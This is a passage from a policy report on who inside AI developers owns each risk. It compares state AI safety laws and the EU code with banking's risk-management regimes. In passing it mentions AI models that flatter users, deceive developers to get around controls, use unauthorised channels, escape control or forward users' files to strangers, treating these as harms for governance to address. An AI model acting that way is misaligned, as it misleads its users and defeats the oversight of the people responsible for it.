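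| New York's RAISE Act | Three contacts for government | Framework describes the practices in detail | None | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Contacts for government | Framework describes the practices | Independent, every year from 2028 | 72 hours |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

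#### California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. They include capability thresholds, the protection of model weights, and the risks of the developer's own use of its models. The ninth is "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest. SB 53 lets the developer decide what these practices are and whether to name anybody.

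SB 53 may do more about unowned risks through its rules on employee reports. Large developers must give certain employees a way to report serious dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing doesn't have to receive the report about it. Officers and directors can appoint an owner for a risk, so an engineer can report an unowned risk to them without volunteering to own it.

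However, the anonymous reporting process is only for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of the most serious incidents. If a risk has no owner, the person who notices it may not have that responsibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of SB 53, but the developer doesn't have to let her use the anonymous process. Developers would be wise to open it to everyone.

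#### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's list of subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one.

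It also requires large developers to give the state a first, second and third contact. The contacts must take questions from government, which helps when a regulator needs a quick answer, but they don't need any power over a model, so a company could name three lawyers. The developer must update its statement whenever the information changes materially, and otherwise every two years. It therefore has to keep track of whether a contact has left, but it has no such duty for risk owners.

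The state office that administers the Act may add reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers for a list of risk owners without a new law.

#### Illinois

Illinois will be the first state to require AI developers to undergo an outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Developers must file contact details from 2027. From 2028, they must also publish frameworks and undergo yearly audits. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls.

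An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes this assessment more fully. It requires the auditor's report to cover the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. Someone designated as accountable and empowered to act comes close to ISO's definition of a risk owner.

The wording still concerns whoever runs the framework, not an owner for each risk. At Anthropic, for example, the auditor would probably look at the Responsible Scaling Officer and might never find out who owns the risk of agents breaking into other companies' systems.

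Lawmakers in the other two states also considered audit requirements. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* says that initial proposals in California included them, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York dropped them from its final law.

### Standards and promises

Some widely used standards have broader rules on roles, but developers choose whether to adopt them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that an organisation document who does what about AI risks and make executives responsible for decisions about them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for relevant roles, which makes it more explicit about authority than the EU code's list of resources. It also requires internal audits. The state laws may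 encourage developers to use such standards, because a developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so it places no legal duty on a developer to name a risk owner.

### Noticing a gap or filling in a form

The case for these duties is that a company has to find out who is responsible for a risk before it can write the answer down. Suppose a developer is preparing the description of responsibilities that the EU code requires in its safety framework, and the heads of research and product each write that the other owns the risks of agents in internal use. They had no reason to compare their answers until a lawyer needed a single one for the AI Office. The code and the state laws also require regular reviews of the framework, which give the company more chances to notice the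 problem.

There is some evidence that legal duties prompt companies to write more about responsibility. SaferAI found little about risk owners in most of the frameworks that developers had published voluntarily, whereas the framework OpenAI wrote to meet new legal requirements has a section on allocating responsibility. But OpenAI may have been describing arrangements it already had, and nothing in the framework shows that writing it uncovered a risk that had no owner.

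The main worry is that developers will produce documents and change nothing else. A company could probably satisfy SB 53's governance requirement with a few sentences about senior leaders and regular meetings. It also has a reason to be vague, because California and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company whose framework lets the head of safety stop any launch may be breaking the law the first time the chief executive overrules her, while one that promises only to "consider" her advice can overrule her without breaking its framework. xAI had already moved towards this vaguer kind of wording when it revised its framework in August 2025.

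The fines are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. For the smallest companies these rules cover, which have $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. The developer pays the fine rather than the executive who ignored a risk, whereas British regulators can act against individual senior bankers.

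Outside checks make it harder for developers to comply only on paper. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to verification. In the EU, the AI Office can ask signatories for records of the key decisions in their risk management. Such records might show whether a risk owner has ever delayed a model, and an auditor or regulator will learn much more from them than from the framework alone.

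Regulators need enough people to make these checks. The drafters of the EU safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also complained that at the AI Office, which asks developers to assign their risks, it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" of AI, because employees constantly had urgent deadlines.

### Everyday harms

Even a developer that follows these rules in good faith may overlook a risk they don't cover. The three states' laws focus on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

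Most of the harms in the incidents described earlier fall outside this definition. It leaves out a chatbot that flatters its users, rules that allow romantic conversations with children, sexualised images of real people, and an assistant that forwards one person's files to a stranger. Because the damage must come from a single incident, students who gradually stop checking what AI products tell them wouldn't count either, however many there were.

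The Hugging Face breach is a borderline case. A cyberattack by agents can count as a catastrophe, but only if it causes enormous damage. The states also require reports when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents using an unauthorised message board meet that description.

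The EU code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination, as well as sexual images made without consent.

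But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. Sexualised images could fail the first condition, because much weaker models can produce them. Flattery could fail it for the same reason, even though hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A leak of one user's files wouldn't spread widely, although an attack that worked on everyone's email assistant might. Developers have to make these judgements themselves, and they have less work to do if they conclude that a risk isn't systemic.

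Other laws cover some of the remaining risks. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state laws and proposals on AI concern bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. But forbidding a harm doesn't determine who inside the company must prevent it. A developer could also apply the EU code's four responsibilities to these risks. It could start by naming a product executive to own the risk of leaked files and someone outside the product team to monitor the executive's work.

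## Has explicit assignment worked in other industries?

Banks were using the three lines model, which divides responsibility for risk among managers, risk teams and auditors, long before AI developers published safety frameworks. Their experience is the closest available test of what Schuett and the EU code recommend. Some of the evidence is encouraging, especially on powerful risk officers and internal audits, but nobody has shown that the model as a whole prevents harm.

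### A popular model that few people have tested

Schuett cites two surveys on the use of the three lines model. Huibers (2015) surveyed 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, and 75% said their organisation followed it. Bantleon and colleagues (2021) surveyed 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 88% had implemented the model, and the figure for financial institutions was 96%. Schuett found no public evidence that large technology companies or medium-sized AI laboratories had implemented it.

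The surveys probably overstate how common the model is. Huibers excluded people who hadn't heard of it. Both surveys covered only internal auditors, so they missed companies without an audit team. An auditor may also say that a company follows the model even if its second line exists mainly on an organisation chart.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risks to an acceptable level, keeps the board informed or improves compliance with risk rules. One reason he suggests is that companies implement the model so differently that they are hard to compare. Another is that scholars may prefer to study profits because most practitioners care about those. The model's popularity also makes it hard to study. If 96% of financial institutions use it, researchers can compare them only with the other 4%, which are probably unusual in other ways.

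He also says randomised trials of organisational changes aren't feasible, but some parts of the model could be tested this way. A company with 200 business units could draw lots to decide which 50 its auditors visit first, then count the incidents in each group a year later.

The existing research on internal audit is weaker than that. *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello et al., 2020) surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with other units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within one company removes differences between companies. But auditors tend to visit units that look risky, and a unit often improves after an unusually bad year, with or without an audit. The managers' perceptions could also be wrong. Schuett mentions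 other studies in which internal audit strengthened control systems or helped companies prevent and detect fraud.

Andersen and colleagues (2022) found that, among the 500 largest companies in Denmark, those that followed first and second line practices more closely had better financial results. Good risk management may have made them more profitable, but profitable companies can also more easily afford a risk team. Profit is also a poor measure of harm to the public, since a company can make money from a product that hurts people who aren't its customers.

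*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) addresses the question more directly. It scored more than 70 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. A group scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive paid nearly as much as the chief executive, or if its board had an experienced and active risk committee. Groups with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Between 1995 and 2010, groups with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses later.

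The scores may not have caused the difference, since a cautious chief executive might both pay the risk officer well and avoid risky mortgages. The study also measured danger to the banks and their shareholders, although a bank's collapse usually hurts other people too. Its index covers the second line and the board, but not whether each risk had a named owner in the first line. The study therefore supports giving a chief risk officer high status more than it supports mapping who owns each risk.

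### Named managers at British banks

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the closest thing to a large trial of making named individuals responsible. It followed a parliamentary commission that concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided accountability for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019.

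Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. Anyone taking a top post, such as chief executive, head of operations or chair of the board's risk committee, needs approval from one or both of them. Each firm must also allocate certain responsibilities prescribed by the regulators, such as responsibility for its approach to outsourcing, among these senior managers.

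Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers, including when they delegate work. Regulators can penalise managers personally if they don't.

The firm combines the statements in a management responsibilities map. The FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, part of its rulebook, requires the map to name the managers and show who reports to whom and how people share or divide responsibilities. If a firm gives one of the FCA's prescribed responsibilities to two people, it must explain why. The FCA also wants a checklist confirming that somebody holds each of these responsibilities, and a map that demonstrates "no gaps in the allocation of responsibilities". The PRA (2016) made a map of its own managers when the regime began, and wrote that a map shouldn't leave "gaps or underlaps" in accountability.

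Firms must also take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information the job requires. According to the FCA's guidance, this should include unresolved concerns from regulators, an assessment of which issues to deal with first, and "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". A developer could apply the same rule when one team hands a model to another, as well as when a new manager takes over. In the earlier handover example, the safety team's opinion that its March tests provided little evidence about languages other than English would have been more useful to the product team than the pass rate.

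The British map is much less detailed than a list of individual risks. If a bank's head of operations is responsible for all its technology, the map would show no gap, even though there may be nobody working for her who checks whether a new chatbot reveals other customers' balances. The regime relies on her fear of personal consequences to make her look for such gaps.

#### What the regulator found

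The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on regulatory data, interviews, a survey of its own supervisors and a survey covering 140 firms. It also quoted a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. The most relevant answers were as follows.

| Who answered | What they were asked | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 117 senior managers | Has the regime meaningfully improved behaviour in the industry? | 94% |
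| 119 firms, through their governance staff | The same | 96% |
| PRA supervisors | Has the regime helped you hold individuals to account? | About 70% |
| Employees of Banking Standards Board members | Do your senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong? | 58% in 2016, 66% in 2019 |

The PRA itself advises caution about the first two results, which come from a survey of regulated firms by their regulator. A senior manager has little to gain from telling the PRA that its rules achieved nothing. Reid points out in *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime* that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions the PRA regulated. The small sample is a lesser problem, because if the PRA had picked 120 firms at random and they had answered honestly, a result of 95% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

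The employees' answers are more informative because the employees were judging somebody else and weren't answering their own regulator. Agreement rose by eight points, but a third of employees still didn't agree in 2019. The 2016 survey came in the year the regime began, so it isn't a clean baseline. The rise might also reflect other changes in banking or the firms that had since joined the survey.

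Some firms reported more specific improvements, including better handovers between senior staff and clearer responsibilities for the board. Supervisors benefited too. When the PRA identifies a serious risk at a bank, it increasingly writes to ask which senior manager is responsible for dealing with it. This makes an unowned risk harder to ignore, because the bank has to name someone in its reply.

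The evidence on consequences for individuals is less encouraging. Firms must notify regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received only 16 such notifications about senior managers, while firms had about 7,850 senior manager posts. That is roughly one notification a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA calls this number modest but says it is hard to know what the right number would be.

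Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events after which they cut a responsible person's bonus or other variable pay. But the rules on such cuts are older than the regime, and the PRA couldn't confirm that the regime had made them more effective.

Regulators have rarely used their power to punish senior managers. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a legal commentary from May 2026, says they have brought no cases under the "duty of responsibility", which lets them act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking a rule in that manager's area. But they have used the regime's separate conduct rules. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. He had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed a contractor properly.

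Abarca's case resembles the contractor-run AI tests described earlier, except that he was already on record as the person responsible. The regulator could ask what he had done to check that the contractor was ready without first establishing whose job that was, but it still took five years to reach a penalty.

A shortage of cases doesn't prove that the regime has failed, because managers who fear a penalty may behave well enough to avoid one. To find out whether it has worked, researchers would have to compare how often banks got into serious trouble before and after 2016 and allow for everything else that changed after the crisis, rather than rely on surveys and counts of penalties.

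#### Ten years on

The government and the regulators now aim to halve the regime's regulatory burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says that several of the regime's legal requirements don't further improve governance or conduct.

The biggest planned change concerns the certification part of the regime, which requires employers to certify every year that certain staff are fit for their jobs. These are staff below senior manager level whose work could cause significant harm. Most respondents to the Treasury's consultation favoured removing this requirement from the law. Several said the certificate had become a formality, but a minority worried that removing the requirement would weaken accountability below the top level. The government also plans to repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide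 what the statements must contain.

Ministers introduced a bill with these reforms on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm HFW's briefing *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). UK Parliament's page for the bill, *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026), shows that it had moved from the Lords to the Commons by September.

The government intends to keep senior managers individually accountable. This suggests that, after ten years, both officials and firms find naming the responsible managers more valuable than the yearly certificates. But firms prefer fewer rules, and the government is pursuing these reforms partly to help the financial industry grow, so the choice of what to keep is only weak evidence about what prevents harm.

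A smaller change loosened the reporting rules in a way that could hide a gap. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to tell regulators about changes to their statements and maps, and they need to submit only the latest version. If responsibility for a risk passes from one manager to a second and then to a third within that time, the regulator may never learn that the second manager held it. Firms must still keep their maps up to date at all times.

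Regulators were less willing to relax the rules on empty posts. A firm can let someone without approval fill in for a senior manager if the vacancy is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Previously, that person could serve for only 12 weeks. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) now gives firms 12 weeks to apply for approval and lets the temporary manager continue while regulators consider the application. Several firms had asked for 24 to 26 weeks, but the PRA refused, partly because unfilled roles leave gaps in accountability and a longer period might come to seem normal.

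### Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Critics of the three lines model argue that it can give everyone a role and still fail to control risk. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), whose argument Schuett summarises, identified four weaknesses. The first line's incentives often favour profit. The second line is often too close to the people it monitors, and may lack the skills to challenge them. Internal auditors may also lack the necessary knowledge. Davies and Zhivitskaya add that the model can create a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

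Credit Suisse illustrates several of these problems. The Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm that managed one man's fortune, couldn't cover its losses on a few large bets on shares. The *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for the bank's board, found no fraud by the bank's staff. It also found that the bank had the necessary controls and that they had revealed the danger.

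At times in 2020, the bank's potential loss on Archegos was more than ten times the bank's own limit. Risk staff raised concerns, and a committee of senior managers discussed Archegos in September, but not again until March 2021. Meanwhile, the bank asked Archegos to accept stricter terms but didn't insist. In the weeks before the collapse, the bank paid Archegos about $2.4 billion as the firm's bets temporarily rose in value.

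The report describes a business that put short-term profit first, although the bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020. This fits Arndorfer and Minto's criticism of incentives. The business had two co-heads, and the head of its own risk team had come from its sales side. Departures had left both the first and second lines short of experience. Plenty of people were formally responsible for Archegos, but none of them reduced the bank's exposure in time.

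Credit Suisse ran some of this business through British subsidiaries that the senior managers regime covered, and the PRA fined those subsidiaries £87 million in 2023. Personal accountability didn't prevent the loss either, though one failure can't show how many others the regime may have prevented.

Silicon Valley Bank had a more obvious gap, with no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. British firms must apply for approval of a successor in just over a third of that time. The bank, which served technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank collapsed.

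The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes problems that began long before the post was empty, so the vacancy alone does not explain the collapse. The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, when it had a chief risk officer. In April 2022, it responded by changing the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk, and the board did not hold them to account.

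A good risk officer with the board's support might have rejected the new assumptions. In Arndorfer and Minto's terms, the bank needed a second line with enough independence and skill to challenge the people who had bought the bonds. Hiring someone without that independence and skill would have filled the post but probably not saved the bank. Everyone knew the post was empty, so a map of responsibilities would have revealed nothing new and could have helped only if someone had been willing to act on it.

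#### "They did it badly"

Defenders of the model can say that these banks implemented it badly. Schuett mentions poor implementation as a possible explanation for past scandals but still counts the scandals as weak evidence against the model. He thinks the criticisms deserve attention but don't call the whole model into question, and notes that practitioners have improved it over time. Ellul and Yerramilli's results give the defenders some support. Banks with stronger and more independent risk functions did better in the crisis, which suggests that how well a bank implements the model makes a difference.

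But this defence can excuse almost any failure. Whenever a bank with three lines collapses, somebody can find a weak risk officer or a careless auditor and conclude that the bank never really had three lines. A fairer test would define good implementation beforehand. For example, researchers could count a bank as having a working second line only if the chief risk officer's post is filled, the officer reports directly to the board, and managers respond to every broken limit within 30 days. They could then check whether such banks fail less often.

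A risk management model is also less useful than it looks in a diagram if many well-funded companies implement it badly. Credit Suisse had far more experience of formal risk management than any AI developer, and supervisors in several countries were watching it. A developer that sets up the same roles should expect to make at least some of the same mistakes.

Critics also object that the model is too expensive, since each extra layer of oversight takes time. This is hard to judge because in most years a bank can't tell whether its risk staff are preventing a disaster or only slowing everyone down. In the Archegos case, the bank paid its risk staff every year, and those who raised concerns could have saved it billions in 2021 if it had acted on their warnings.

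### Would more lines help?

Some critics want to add more lines of defense. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line for financial institutions, made up of supervisory authorities and external auditors, who would work closely with internal audit. This is a sensible way to address the problem of independence.

Silicon Valley Bank had such outsiders, however. Federal Reserve supervisors had found many weaknesses, including in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but by the Federal Reserve's own account, they didn't fully appreciate how serious the problems were and didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. A fourth line can be as slow as the first three, and managers may relax because they expect a supervisor to catch their mistakes, much as Sagan's guards relied on one another.

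Another proposal, the five lines of assurance, was developed gradually by several scholars and organisations, including Leech and Hanlon (2016). It makes the board and the most senior executives separate lines, with active duties for managing risk. This could have helped at Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank, where senior people had too little information or didn't act on what they had. But the three lines model already makes the board responsible for oversight, and calling the board a line wouldn't ensure that its members read the reports they receive.

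Davies and Zhivitskaya think that more lines would overcomplicate the model, and that firms and regulators don't want structural changes. The second point is more about how hard it would be to persuade people than about which model is best. The first is stronger, because both banks already had enough people with a duty to act but lacked someone who would insist that they did.

An AI developer might still want a fourth line of outside supervision, because most AI developers have had little of it and it could bring in knowledge and authority that nobody inside the company has. This reason applies less to banks, which for generations have had supervisors with the power to demand records and close them down.

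### What may not carry over to AI

Even good evidence from banking might not apply to AI developers. Schuett's reasons are that these developers concentrate on research and that AI is a general-purpose technology.

Research matters because people can assign a risk only after they have some idea of it. A bank that offers a new kind of mortgage knows roughly how it could lose money, since borrowers may not repay. A research lead who trains a larger model may not know whether the model can find security flaws until somebody tests it, and by then staff may already be using it. This is a difference of degree, since before 2008 banks also sold products whose dangers they badly misunderstood, even though the products had owners.

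Arndorfer and Minto's criticism about second-line skills is more serious for AI companies because AI raises such a wide range of risks. Somebody who challenges a bank's lending needs to understand loans, but the second line at a company with a popular chatbot may have to judge medical advice, fraud, emotional dependence and computer security within the same week. Few people can do all of this well, so the company would need several specialists and somebody to make sure that together they cover every risk.

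British timetables would also be slow for a developer. If major models arrive about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, a company could release at least one during the six months that British firms have to report a change of owner. Approval has become faster, with the PRA's median time for deciding on a senior manager falling from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. Even so, a developer would have to replace an absent owner within days, without waiting for a regulator.

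Financial firms can also fail quickly. Archegos and Silicon Valley Bank both collapsed within days, after months of warnings. Their managers had time to act during those months but almost none once the crisis started. That supports deciding in advance who can stop a model, because nobody will have time to negotiate it when an agent is already inside another company's systems.

Founder control could be a bigger difference. The three lines model relies on a board that can overrule the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the board can't easily act against him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. An auditor who knows this may hesitate to report something the founder doesn't want to hear.

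British regulators partly address this problem at banks, where a chief executive needs their approval to take the job and remains personally accountable to them. Neither the EU code nor the American state laws give a regulator that power over the head of an AI developer. But a founder's control can also help if the founder takes a risk seriously, because he or she can quickly appoint an owner, give that person authority over every team, and ignore shareholders who object to the resulting delay.

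Banks can also measure their exposure more easily. Credit Suisse could compare its potential loss on Archegos with a limit in dollars, so nobody could reasonably deny that the limit had been broken. A developer has no equally clear unit for the danger that a model will deceive its users. Its risk officer may spend weeks arguing about whether a test result is alarming before anyone discusses what to do. The harm may also fall mostly on outsiders, whereas a bank that makes a reckless bet usually loses its own money first.

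Schuett concludes that developers should ask how to implement the three lines model effectively, instead of whether it is effective in general. This is good advice for a company that has already decided to use the model. A company that is still deciding needs to know what else it could do with the money. It might have to choose between a risk team of 20 people and 20 more safety researchers, and it can't learn from studies of banks which would prevent more harm.
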